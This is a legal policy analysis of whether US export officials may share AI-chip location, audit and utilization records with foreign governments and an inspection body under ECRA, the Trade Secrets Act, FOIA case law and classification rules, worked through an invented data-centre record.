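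The argument has some force, but there is a better explanation for paragraph (3). Its first version, which Congress added to section 12(c) in December 1981, required agencies to share information relevant to enforcement rather than just permitting it, according to the text and notes in ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)*. A duty to share is useful even where nothing forbids sharing. The case-by-case permission in today's clause is harder to explain this way, but it may simply supply the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. If so, foreign governments do not become part of "the public" just because the paragraph doesn't mention them. But an official would still need authority from somewhere else to share with them, because the paragraph doesn't expressly permit it.

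### How far the 1981 opinion reaches

Two parts of the Justice Department's reasoning apply almost unchanged to foreign governments. First, its reading of "public disclosure" does not depend on whether the recipient is American. Second, if the Secretary may publish a record to the whole world, the Secretary can presumably also give it to one government.

The rest applies poorly to foreign governments. The Paperwork Reduction Act authorizes sharing among federal agencies but not with foreign governments. It also puts the receiving agency's staff under the same secrecy rules and penalties as the staff who collected the information. An FBI agent who leaks a licence file can go to prison under US law, but if a foreign official leaks it, the United States may be able to do little more than complain.

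The debates in Congress are a further difficulty. The Senate committee in 1979 did not want to expose exporters' transactions to "foreign and domestic competitors", and one member of the House warned that foreign competitors would benefit especially. A government that owns or subsidizes a chip company is close to being a competitor. Senator Orrin Hatch, whose amendment became the final text, also noted that licence applications "contain sensitive national security information". When the Department of Commerce welcomed the *Wisconsin Project* ruling in 2003, it similarly warned that public disclosure could help "proliferating countries or terrorists". A foreign ministry is still not the public, but a court that considered the clause's purpose might hesitate to let BIS send files to a rival because of the word "public" alone.

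The opinion is also from August 1981, four months before Congress added paragraph (3), so the Department never had to answer the argument based on the list of recipients. BIS cannot settle the matter by announcing its own view, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024). In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) expects the decision to bring more litigation against agencies that rely on broad statutory terms. The *Lessner* judges had already thought deference inappropriate in a FOIA case, since Congress is supposed to decide what is secret.

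The narrow reading is probably right, but it only removes an obstacle to sending a record. A national interest determination removes that obstacle and also supplies the authority to send the record, which the narrow reading does not. An official should therefore get the determination and keep the narrow reading as a backup argument.

### How to write the national interest determination

The Commerce Secretary makes the determination, and the clause does not limit who may receive the information or what form the determination takes. The Justice Department advised in 1981 that a determination can cover a whole class of information, and that the President can direct the Secretary to make one, as President Carter had done. Nothing in the current clause prevents either. The phrase "case-by-case" applies to sharing with certain federal agencies, not to the Secretary's determination. BIS could therefore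 make a standing determination for transfers under an AI agreement, much as the State Department has done for its own arms-export records.

The Secretary's determination needs careful wording, because protection ends when the Secretary determines that "the release of such information" is in the national interest. If the Secretary finds, without qualification, that releasing the record of the 512 chips serves the national interest, and BIS sends it to the ally, a competitor of Example Cloud could file a FOIA request and argue that the finding lifted the protection for everyone. The Srebrenica case suggests that the competitor would lose, but the statute in that case had no national-interest exception.

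The determination can prevent this problem if it names the recipient, the entries and the purpose, and states that release to anyone else remains contrary to the national interest. The 1981 opinion supports such a partial release, since it describes the Secretary as waiving confidentiality "to the extent of such a transfer".

The determination should also explain how the transfer serves the policies in ECRA. In the Lessner case, the judges accepted "national interest" as a real limit on Commerce partly because Congress's findings and declarations of policy help define it. Giving this explanation is easy when the recipient is an ally investigating diversion. It is harder when the recipient is a rival, because the official has to explain why giving data to a country that the controls are meant to restrict will make the controls, or an agreement that supports them, work better.

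If BIS puts a standing determination into its export regulations, section 1762 requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance and explain the change. The section does not require BIS to seek public comment.

### What BIS has published about foreign recipients

BIS has already told the public that it may send some records abroad. The Privacy Act, which protects personal information in federal files, requires agencies to publish a notice for each system of records about individuals, with a list of "routine uses", meaning disclosures that do not need the individual's consent. The Department of Commerce's *System of Records Notices* (2015) covers people whom BIS identifies in export transactions, licence applications and investigations. Three of its routine uses matter for treaty partners:

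| Routine use | Possible recipient | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A foreign agency that investigates, prosecutes or enforces | The records indicate a violation or potential violation |
| 12 | A foreign or international authority with similar duties | There is an indication of a violation or potential violation of law |
| 13 | A "foreign government" or organization | Audit, oversight or "meeting treaty obligations as authorized by law", and only what is necessary and relevant |

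The notice is good evidence that BIS does not regard every transfer to a foreign government as forbidden, but weak evidence of what the confidentiality clause means. It predates ECRA, deals with personal data, and includes an acknowledgment that section 12(c) protects some of the same records. Because routine use 13 contains the words "as authorized by law", the official also has to find authority elsewhere. Once the official has another legal basis for sending the rest of the file, the notice can be used to satisfy the Privacy Act for the names of the data centre's staff.

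### What a company can do to stop a release

Example Cloud might object to any of this. A company that wants to stop an agency from releasing its data would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It would argue that the decision to release the data was arbitrary or illegal.

Section 1762 takes most of that away. It exempts functions under ECRA, including national interest determinations, from the APA's requirements for public notice and comment and from its provisions on court review. The exemption does not cover FOIA (section 552 of title 5), so a journalist who wants the record can sue BIS, but the company that wants to keep it secret mostly cannot.

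The company can still make a narrower claim, that BIS has plainly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made this claim after BIS put it on the Entity List in July 2020 over human rights, arguing that ECRA did not allow BIS to list companies for that reason. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, the district court refused in October 2021 to suspend the listing because Esquel was unlikely to win, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal in 2022. Judge Katsas described Esquel's claim as one about "clear and mandatory legal limits", so a limit that reasonable lawyers can read in two ways would not support such a claim.

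The uncertainty over "public disclosure" would therefore help BIS in court. If the Secretary has made a determination, the company has almost nothing to rely on. If not, it can rely on the words "shall be withheld", but they do not clearly cover a confidential transfer between governments, which the company would have to show. The company could also try a constitutional claim, for example that the government had taken its trade secrets without compensation.

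All of this assumes that the company finds out in time. The confidentiality clause does not require BIS to warn it.

Section 1762 shields the agency's decision from review, but this gives individual officials only limited protection, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for an official to disclose information without authorization. The official who sends the file therefore has more reason than anyone to want the Secretary's determination in writing.

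### The three invented requests under the clause

The ally's export-control agency is asking about one batch of chips to investigate a suspected resale. The clause almost certainly permits the transfer if there is a determination limited to this batch and this agency. The purpose is enforcement, the agency can keep the file confidential, and routine uses 1 and 12 cover any names of individuals. Without a determination, the transfer probably still would not breach the clause, but the official would need another source of authority.

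The **rival government** wants complete records, including utilization, for every large batch in the host country. The clause does not distinguish between allies and rivals, so a determination would probably make this transfer lawful too. This is less certain than the ally's case, because the debates in Congress show fear of this kind of recipient and no court has considered such a case. The determination would have to cover a class of records and explain how sharing with a rival serves ECRA's policies. It might not apply to the utilization figure if Example Cloud volunteered it, since the clause may not cover that figure. Without a determination, the official should refuse.

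The **inspection body** wants monthly updates, which call for a standing determination, and the 1981 opinion supports one. The argument that this is a confidential exchange between governments is weaker here because the body is not a government, although neither was the Security Council. If a standing determination names the body, the transfers are probably lawful, with about the same confidence as for the rival. Some of the inspectors are the rival's citizens, so the Secretary should make the finding on the assumption that the rival may learn whatever the body learns. Without a determination, this request should also be refused.

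## Apply trade secret law

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information to anyone unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". This covers giving a chip record to a foreign ministry in confidence, even though that may not be "public disclosure". The Act is therefore a harder barrier than ECRA's confidentiality clause, which leaves room to argue about who counts as the public, because the official has to identify a legal power to send the record.

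A national interest determination by the Commerce Secretary should supply the power to share most of the record. That power may not exist for information BIS holds outside ECRA, such as a utilization figure that Example Cloud volunteered.

### What the Act covers

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021) protects a very broad range of business information, including a company's trade secrets, processes, operations and apparatus, its identity, its confidential statistics, and the amount or source of its income and spending. Officials may not disclose any of this "in any manner or to any extent" without authority. The ban applies whether the company filed the information or the official learned it during an inspection, so the Act also covers the photographs a BIS inspector takes in a data hall. An official who violates it faces a fine, up to a year in prison,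 or both, and also loses their job.

The Act binds federal employees and a few others, such as company staff formally assigned to an agency. It does not mention private auditors accredited by BIS or the chipmaker's engineers who run the landmark servers. BIS would probably need to bind both groups by contract.

It is unsettled whether the Act stops one federal agency from passing information to another. The Department of Justice acknowledged in its 1981 opinion on export data that a literal reading would forbid this, and that earlier opinions had avoided the question by finding some authority for the sharing. Even if the Act allows sharing between agencies, that would not permit disclosure to a treaty partner, which is outside the US government.

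### When disclosure is "authorized by law"

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). As a government contractor, the carmaker Chrysler had to file reports on its workforce and its efforts to employ women and minorities. In 1975 a defence agency decided to release some of these reports to outsiders who had requested them under FOIA. The agency relied on a Labor Department regulation that allowed release in the public interest, and Chrysler sued to stop the release.

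The justices unanimously held that the Trade Secrets Act binds the heads of agencies, rejecting the government's argument that Congress had aimed it at leaks by individual employees. On the government's reading, anything an agency head approved would count as authorized by law, whatever the statutes provided. An official therefore cannot rely on a superior's signature, even the Secretary's, unless the superior has the legal power to approve the disclosure.

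A regulation can supply the authority if it meets these conditions:

1. It is a substantive rule, meaning one that affects people's rights and obligations. Guidance and internal procedures do not qualify.
2. It rests on a power from Congress, and a court can reasonably conclude that Congress contemplated rules of this kind when it granted the power.
3. The agency followed the procedures that Congress requires, which normally include public notice and a chance to comment.

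The Labor Department's regulation affected people's rights. But it rested on an executive order against discrimination, and the justices could not trace it to any statute in which Congress had been concerned with releasing business secrets. The department had also issued it without the required notice and comment. The general "housekeeping" statute, which lets department heads manage their own records, did not authorize the regulation. Neither did FOIA, which gives no authority to release what it exempts.

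The justices refused to treat a power to collect information as a power to disclose it. A statute that lets Commerce demand the location of every exported chip therefore does not, by itself, authorize anyone to send those locations abroad.

### How the business-information exemption widens the ban

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone. In principle, it permits but does not require an agency to withhold this information. *Chrysler* confirmed that a company cannot use FOIA to force an agency to keep the company's data secret.

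*CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987) largely removed that freedom. Three insurance companies wanted to keep their workforce reports from an advocacy group, Women Employed. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief For The Federal Respondents In Opposition* (1988), the court held that the Act forbids the release of such information unless an effective regulation authorizes it. So once a company shows that its data fall within Exemption 4, the agency cannot choose to release them without such a regulation, as the D.C. Circuit later confirmed in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall*.

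The insurers lost anyway, because information then counted as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm (or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future). The Labor Department had reasonably found that release would not cause such harm. The U.S. Supreme Court abolished the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the yearly food-stamp sales of individual grocery stores. The justices ruled that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

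*Argus Leader* concerns what information the public can demand, but read together with *CNA*, it also expands what officials are barred from disclosing voluntarily. An official can no longer release a company's private figures on the ground that they seem harmless.

The information still has to be commercial. Cozen O'Connor's *Ninth Circuit Orders Release of Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports* (2025) describes a July 2025 ruling that contractors' workforce reports, which count employees by race, sex and job category, fall outside Exemption 4. Chip purchases and computing capacity look much more like the grocers' sales figures than like those employee counts, so this limit is unlikely to take much of a chip record outside the exemption.

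An official in Washington should assume that *CNA* applies, although there is a respectable argument that the court went too far. The government argued in that case that the Act is no wider than the three older laws that Congress merged to create it in 1948. If that were right, an agency could be free to disclose some information that is exempt under FOIA. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument after a long study of the history. The official should also note the words "at least" in the ruling, because the Act may protect some information that Exemption 4 does not.

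### Which authority is safest for the official who signs

**A national interest determination** is the best authority available now. The government lost *Chrysler* because it could find no statute in which Congress had considered the release of business secrets. ECRA's confidentiality clause covers that subject and specifies who may decide. The Department of Justice reached the same conclusion about the clause's predecessor in 1981, adding that the authority need not mention the particular disclosure.

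The Secretary's determination seems to lift the ban in the Trade Secrets Act as well as the one in ECRA, though a company could object that it lifts only the ECRA ban. A licence application consists almost entirely of information that the Trade Secrets Act covers. If the determination did not satisfy that Act, the Secretary could hardly ever release anything, and the exception in the clause would be pointless. However, the 1981 opinion did not consider foreign recipients.

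**A regulation** suits repeated transfers, because BIS could use one to make a standing determination. ECRA's section 1762 exempts BIS from notice and comment, so skipping that step would not invalidate the rule, though it helped to defeat the Labor Department's regulation in *Chrysler*. BIS would still have to issue a binding rule, because under *Chrysler* a policy statement or an interpretation cannot authorize disclosure. Inviting comments anyway would take little effort and would help protect the rule if a court found that it rested partly on powers outside ECRA. A regulation that cites only the power to collect chip data would fail.

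**An executive agreement**, which the President concludes without the Senate's consent, is risky to rely on alone. In *Chrysler*, the Court would not accept a presidential order as sufficient unless the disclosure could be traced to a grant of power from Congress. The government could answer that the President has independent constitutional powers in foreign affairs, which the employment order in *Chrysler* did not involve. That argument is serious but untested, and an official who relied on it would risk its failing. If Congress has approved the agreement by statute, the authority to disclose depends on that statute's wording.

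**A treaty** with the Senate's consent ranks as federal law under the Constitution, but courts apply it directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it takes effect without further legislation. A treaty that names the data and the recipient, and that the Senate understood to be self-executing, should count as authorization. A promise that the parties will "exchange information as appropriate" probably would not. Congress has sometimes written the permission into a statute. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it put an exception for the treaty body's Technical Secretariat in the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*. Section 4588 of title 50 of the Code also expressly lets certain information go to a "foreign governmental entity of a United States ally or partner", but no such wording exists for chip records.

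Until it does, the official should have the Secretary's written determination before sending anything, even if there is also a treaty. The determination should state that it authorizes the disclosure for the purposes of section 1905. The Secretary can cite the treaty or agreement as the reason the transfer is in the national interest.

The document also helps if anyone later accuses the official of a crime. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived entry in its manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the employee *knew* that official policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure. That would be very hard to prove against someone holding the Secretary's determination, and easier against someone who had acted on a spoken instruction after agency lawyers advised against it. The administration that ordered a transfer is unlikely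 to prosecute anyone for it, but federal prosecutors ordinarily have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could do so.

### What the company can do in court

*Chrysler* held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself. It has to sue under the APA instead, but for data under ECRA, section 1762 bars most of those suits.

The justices refused companies a direct right to sue mainly because companies could already sue under the APA. Example Cloud could argue that this reason doesn't apply where Congress has removed APA review. It would probably lose, because the justices also found nothing in the Act suggesting that Congress meant to let companies sue, and Congress presumably knew what it was removing in section 1762.

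If Example Cloud *volunteered* its utilization figure, however, and BIS does not hold the figure under ECRA, the company can bring an ordinary APA suit before BIS sends it. BIS would struggle to name any law that authorizes the transfer. Utilization is the number in the record that the company most wants to keep private, and it could also be the one the company can best defend.

### What is secret in a chip record, and to whom it matters

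For the chip seller, the sensitive information is who its customers are. During the 1979 debates on export confidentiality, which the Department of Justice quoted in its opinion, Representative Dante Fascell described customer names and the prices of goods as information that "is and should be trade secrets". One entry in the hypothetical record shows that Example Cloud bought 512 chips. A competing seller could make modest use of this by approaching Example Cloud when the chips are due for replacement. Together, the equivalent entries for every large batch in the host country would reveal the seller's customer list for that country and the size of each account.

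The data-centre operator cares more about capacity and utilization. The 512 chips could have run for 356,352 chip-hours in February 2028 (512 chips × 29 days × 24 hours). At 71% utilization, they ran for about 253,000 and sat idle for about 103,000. If Example Cloud charges $3 per chip-hour (an invented price), a competitor can estimate that this hall earned at most about $760,000 that month. A customer negotiating a new contract would learn that the company has plenty of spare capacity. The witnesses in *Argus Leader* described much the same harm. They said that grocers estimate their rivals' sales when choosing sites for new stores, and that real figures make those estimates far more accurate.

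Whether a data centre's location is secret depends on the operator. Many operators advertise their sites, and information cannot be confidential if its owner shares it freely. The exact location within a site, such as "Hall 2", is more likely to be secret, and so is the link between a named site and a particular stock of chips. Serial numbers reveal a great deal about a business once somebody can match them to buyers, but little on their own.

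The manufacturer's main secret is the security design, which covers how the chip stores its key, how the firmware answers a challenge, and how the servers detect a false reply. None of this is in the invented record, whose entry for the last check gives only a date, a method and a result. The design would be in the files that a chipmaker gives Commerce to show that its mechanism works. BIS can usually answer a treaty partner without those files and should keep them out of any transfer, because they would help a competing chip designer or someone trying to defeat the checks.

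The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group, raised some of these concerns when it objected to the 2025 chip mandate bills. It warned that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might obtain location data from chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, because manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and abroad. It also warned that concerns about privacy and data sovereignty could push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Sharing the records with foreign governments would add to this commercial concern, since a buyer in the host country would have to consider which governments might see its purchases.

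Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, answers that the Chip Security Act preserves privacy because companies would have to detect and report possible diversion but would not have to surrender proprietary information or customer data. Dorsey adds that a timed signal can confirm a chip's location without sending anything else. This answer is convincing about the signal but less so about the record as a whole. The confidentiality problem comes mainly from the other information BIS collects alongside the location check, since Commerce could combine the result with an end user's name and a site, and an on-site audit collects much more.

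### Whether sharing abroad weakens a later refusal

If BIS sends the record to the ally, a journalist who then requests it under FOIA could argue that BIS can no longer call it confidential after sharing it with a foreign government.

This argument should usually fail under Exemption 4. The test in *Argus Leader* depends on how the *owner* treats the information, and BIS's transfer does not change how Example Cloud treats it. ECRA's confidentiality clause gives BIS a separate ground for withholding the information, as long as the Secretary limited the determination to the ally.

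BIS's position is weaker if the law requires an assurance of privacy. If BIS tells companies that it may give their data to foreign governments, a requester could argue that BIS never promised privacy. BIS can avoid this problem by promising companies that it will withhold the data from the public and share them only with named governments that agree to keep them secret. This is an inference from the reasoning of the four leading cases, none of which involved a foreign recipient.

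A leak is the more serious danger. If the rival publishes the record, BIS can hardly keep claiming that those entries are private, and the secret is lost whatever a court decides about the exemption. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that owners lose their rights in a trade secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it. That rule is about disclosure by the owner, but it shows why the recipient's duty of secrecy matters. Before sharing the data, BIS should get a written promise of secrecy that also covers requests under the recipient's own freedom-of-information law.

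### Whether a company could claim compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. *Monsanto* established that this requirement can cover trade secrets that state law treats as property. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It sued over later amendments that let the EPA publish some of the data and use them to judge other companies' applications.

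The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- **Before 22 October 1972**, the pesticide law was silent about disclosure. Monsanto had no claim for data from this period. The Trade Secrets Act applied, but the justices ruled that it is "not a guarantee of confidentiality".
- **From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978**, the law expressly protected data that the company had marked as trade secrets, if the EPA agreed that they were. Disclosing or using those data could be a taking.
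- **From 1 October 1978**, the law told companies how the EPA could use and disclose their data. A company that still chose to apply could not complain when the EPA did so.

A company that submits data under ECRA is closest to the last position. It knows that the Secretary may release the data in the national interest and accepts this in return for a licence. Example Cloud could reply that the pesticide law specified which data the EPA could release and when, whereas nothing in ECRA indicates that a company's figures might go to a rival government every month. Congress could resolve this fair objection by naming the recipients in the statute before BIS collects the data. Promising strict secrecy in 2027 and permitting sharing in 2029 would be worse, because data submitted between those years would resemble Monsanto's data from the 1970s.

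The claim would not stop a transfer. Where the law authorizes the disclosure, the company can only seek payment afterwards, in the court that hears money claims against the United States. That payment might be small. The justices stressed that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, and a confidential transfer to the ally's investigators gives competitors nothing. If the investigators discover that Example Cloud resold chips illegally and its customers leave, the company probably could not recover that loss, because it would come from what the data revealed about the company and not from a competitor's use of them. A transfer to a rival government that owns chip companies is much more likely to destroy something of value.

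When a company volunteers data, the Trade Secrets Act alone does not support a claim for compensation, but an express promise of confidentiality might. Justice O'Connor, dissenting on this point, thought the Act's criminal penalties gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as such a promise. Suppose a BIS employee writes "we will keep this strictly confidential" to get a utilization figure from Example Cloud. That promise strengthens the case for withholding the figure under FOIA, but it also gives the company an argument for compensation if BIS later shares it. A promise that states its exceptions still supports withholding and avoids that argument.

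### The three invented requests under trade secret law

BIS can send the ally the identifiers, end user, site and last check if the Secretary has made a determination and the ally's agency has agreed in writing to keep them secret. Sharing this information would cause little competitive harm, and a claim for compensation would be weak. Without a determination, the official should refuse to share it, even if an ally is not "the public" under ECRA's clause.

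The **rival** has asked for something close to the chip sellers' customer list for the host country, along with the operators' utilization figures. A determination would probably authorize BIS to transfer what it holds under ECRA, because the Act does not distinguish between friendly and hostile recipients. But this request is the most likely to lead to a successful claim for compensation, especially if the rival's government owns competing firms. BIS could reduce that risk by offering totals instead, if the agreement allows it. The official should withhold any utilization figure that a company volunteered outside ECRA.

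For the **inspection body**, the Secretary should put the standing determination in a binding regulation. The Act does not bind the body's staff, so the agreement itself has to impose a duty of secrecy on them. Some arms control statutes separately address who pays if an inspector steals a secret. BIS may send utilization figures for the chosen data centres only if it collected them under ECRA. Otherwise the body should ask Example Cloud directly. The Trade Secrets Act does not stop a company from handing over its own figures, although its contracts or local law might.

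## Decide whether the data are classified

A single chip record will rarely be classified, but a list of every exported chip, with end users and failed checks, could well be, even if no single entry on it is. The Commerce Secretary's national interest determination does not lift classification, so an official needs a second permission to send classified data abroad. The usual way to get that permission works far better for sharing with close allies than with rivals.

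### Who may classify, and at what level

The classification rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which appears still to be in force in December 2026. In August, the implementing regulation, *Subpart B—Classification* in the eCFR, was still based on the order. As of 4 December, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system for the President, listed no notice of a replacement. But officials have discussed reform since 2022, so it is worth checking the order's status again before relying on the details.

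An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official is an "original classification authority", meaning someone who holds the power to classify from the President or by written delegation.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
3. The information falls within one of eight subject categories.
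4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that could reasonably be expected from unauthorized disclosure.

Information can be classified "Confidential" only if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, "Secret" only if the damage would be serious, and "Top Secret" only if it would be exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

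Only three people at Commerce can make an original decision to classify information, according to the Department of Commerce's *Information Security and Classification Management*: the Secretary, the Director for Security, and the Deputy Under Secretary for BIS. None of them can classify anything above Secret. Other trained staff can classify only "derivatively", by carrying over the marking from an existing classified document or applying a written classification guide. A BIS analyst who thinks a new list of chips should be classified therefore has to take it to one of the three.

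### Which grounds could cover chip data

Under the order, "national security" means national defence or foreign relations. Harm to Nvidia's sales or to Example Cloud's bargaining position does not count, however severe it is. Several of the eight categories could still apply to chip data:

- **Vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure** could cover a list of the sites that BIS checks badly, or a flaw in the chips' security mechanism.
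- **Scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security** could cover a country's total computing capacity.
- **Foreign relations** could cover a file showing that Washington suspects a company close to an allied government.
- **Intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology** would cover the informant or intercepted message behind a failed check.
- **Foreign government information** would cover a tip that an ally gave in confidence. The order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of such information causes damage.

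Military plans and operations would also matter if the end user were an armed force.

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. This rule will matter when checks fail, because a long list of missing chips would embarrass BIS. Embarrassment is not a lawful reason to classify the list, but the risk of showing smugglers which checks they can beat may be. An official who classifies information doesn't have to write out the reason in full at the time, but must be able to defend it in writing if someone challenges it, so it is safer to write it down at the start.

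### Information that came from a company

BIS cannot classify an inventory that Example Cloud made for itself and keeps on its own servers, because the government does not own or control it. The government probably does control the copy that BIS receives, since BIS decides who may see it, although the order does not define "control". An audit report that BIS commissions from a private inspector is an easier case, because the inspector produced it for the government. A chipmaker's logs of timed signals are arguably produced for the government if the chipmaker creates them in order to file them with BIS, but they are not if it would keep them anyway and BIS can only ask to see them.

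Classifying BIS's copy does not silence the company. Example Cloud has signed no secrecy agreement with the United States and can go on telling its customers, or its own government, where its chips are. (The order's sanctions do extend to the government's "licensees", but this probably means firms that handle classified information under a government licence. Applying it to everyone with an export licence would be a stretch.)

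This weakens the case for classifying any single record. The seller, the freight forwarder and the owner of the building already know most of what is in the entry for the 512 chips, so an official would struggle to describe the damage from disclosing it. Making the chipmaker treat its logs as classified would also be awkward, because the company would need staff with security clearances and approved facilities, and some of its landmark servers and engineers are likely to be abroad.

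### When a list becomes classified although its entries are not

Officials may classify a combination of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary tests for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. The order calls this "compilation". Someone has to identify what the combination reveals, so a list does not qualify just because it is long.

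Suppose that BIS starts with the invented record and keeps adding to it:

1. **The record of the 512 chips** shows that one company has a certain stock at one site. It is unclassified.
2. **Every large batch in the host country**, which is what the rival wants, shows how many American chips the country has and who holds them. This is commercially sensitive, but the damage to US defence or foreign relations is hard to name. It is probably unclassified, unless one of the end users is an armed force.
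3. **Every exported chip in the world, with end users and sites**, shows where American-made computing capacity abroad is concentrated, and which few sites matter most. An official could reasonably classify this as Confidential, and perhaps as Secret.
4. **The same list with the method and result of every check** shows how well BIS can detect diversion. This has the strongest claim to be Secret.

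A hypothetical example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose the list covers 2,000 batches, and BIS checked half by on-site audit and half by timed signal. The audits found 54 failures and the signals found 6. Unless the companies in the second group are much more honest, the signals are missing most of the diverted chips. A smuggler couldn't learn this from any single entry, but one with the whole list would quickly work it out and send chips only to sites that BIS checks by signal.

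Utilization figures can have a similar effect. The 71% figure for one hall in one month is a business secret, but figures for every large site over a year might show when and where somebody ran a very large training job, including one for a government.

If a classification guide covers the combination, BIS staff can apply the guide. If the combination reveals something new, the regulation in the eCFR requires them to refer it to an original classification authority.

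An official also has to consider what the recipient already has. The inspection body wants monthly updates. Each might be harmless, but after a year the body could have most of the full list. The rival could do the same by requesting data on one country at a time. Classifying the American copy of the list would not stop either of them from assembling its own.

### The case for classifying the full list

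Criminals and hostile states could use a complete map of exported chips to find weakly supervised stocks to smuggle, or to pick the sites where sabotage or hacking would do the most harm. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump directed national security agencies to guard frontier AI models and the data centers that power them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Keeping a map of overseas AI data centers on an ordinary office network would be hard to reconcile with that directive.

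Classification requires that everyone who reads the list has a security clearance and that the list stays on an approved network. ECRA's confidentiality clause and the Trade Secrets Act forbid certain disclosures but impose neither requirement. Classification also gives BIS a second defence against FOIA requests, as in the Entity List case. If a company challenges an export-control decision in court, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) lets the government show classified material to the judge without showing it to the company.

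These are good reasons to classify the list in the fourth step, and weaker but still reasonable ones for the third. They do not justify classifying the single record, because classification would add little security and make the record much harder to share.

### How classified information reaches a foreign government

The Obama administration's order allows an agency to pass another agency's classified information to a foreign government or an international organization of governments if a statute, the order, its directives or the President permits it, or if the originating agency consents. The sender must ensure that the recipient protects the information as well as the executive branch would.

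The National Disclosure Policy contains the detailed rules for sharing classified military information with foreign governments. An interagency committee chaired by the Defense Department administers the policy, which sets the highest classification level that officials may release to each country for each type of information. A release must be consistent with US foreign policy and military security, clearly benefit the United States, and be limited to what the purpose requires. The recipient must also be able and willing to protect the information roughly as well as the United States does. A Commerce Department list of commercial chips is not obviously military information, so the policy may not govern it directly. The policy would govern anything in the list that came from the Defense Department, and its conditions are a sensible checklist for the rest. Intelligence has separate release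 rules under the Director of National Intelligence.

The recipient's promise of protection usually comes from a general security agreement, a standing agreement between two governments on how each will handle the other's classified information. The recipient typically undertakes to:

- protect the information at an equivalent level
- show it only to people with clearances who need it for their work
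- use it only for the agreed purpose
- obtain consent before passing it to a third country.

The United States has such agreements with many allies. Some cover only military information, so the official has to check whether the agreement with the ally in question covers chip records. If it does not, the two governments would need a supplementary arrangement.

Even ECRA's rules for sharing information among federal agencies are subject to the protection of intelligence and law-enforcement sources and methods. Suppose BIS suspects Example Cloud because an intelligence agency intercepted a message. BIS could still send the ally the identifiers, the site and the last check without saying why it became suspicious. If the ally needs the message itself, the intelligence agency has to agree, because the Commerce Secretary can declassify only what Commerce classified.

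For the **ally**, then, this route works. The two governments probably have an agreement, trust each other's clearances and exchange classified material regularly.

It works poorly for the **rival**, mainly because the data are usually classified to prevent the harm that would follow if the rival, or smugglers supplying it, saw them. An official can hardly record that danger and also certify that the rival will keep the data safe. The two governments are also unlikely to have a security agreement. The President could direct the transfer anyway, but regular transfers would be much harder to defend than a single disclosure like Albright's showing of the Srebrenica photographs.

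The order does not rule out the inspection body, because it could qualify as an international organization of governments. Clearing its staff would be difficult. The body would have to write its own security rules, whereas NATO members have used common rules for decades, and the United States would have to accept clearances that the rival had issued to its own citizens.

For both of these recipients, it is better to send data that were never classified. If BIS has already classified an entry they need, an authorized Commerce official can declassify that entry alone once it no longer meets the tests. Declassification does not make the entry public. The Department of Commerce's *Classification, Declassification, and Public Availability of National Security Information* confirms that declassified information may remain exempt from disclosure under FOIA or other laws.

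### Controlled unclassified information

Most of the chip record will be controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. ECRA's confidentiality clause is one such law. A CUI marking adds rules on storage, labelling and access but does not create a new ground for secrecy. Staff can apply it without an original classification authority.

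The programme remains in force. In September 2026, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that they must carry it out and that waivers are available only on narrow grounds. At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, Commerce reported that its CUI policy, physical safeguards and computer safeguards were complete. The State Department, which might well deliver the records, had not finished its policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

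The CUI regulation (32 CFR part 2002) restricts sharing with foreign recipients much less than the rules on classified information do. An agency may share CUI with a foreign government or international body if this serves a lawful government purpose, complies with the law behind the marking, and does not breach any distribution limit an agency has placed on the document. When the agency makes an agreement with the recipient, it should encourage the recipient to follow US handling rules as far as possible. The recipient's staff do not need US clearances. CUI is therefore the practical category for anything the rival or the inspection body is supposed to receive, although the official still needs the Secretary's determination to satisfy ECRA and the Trade Secrets Act.

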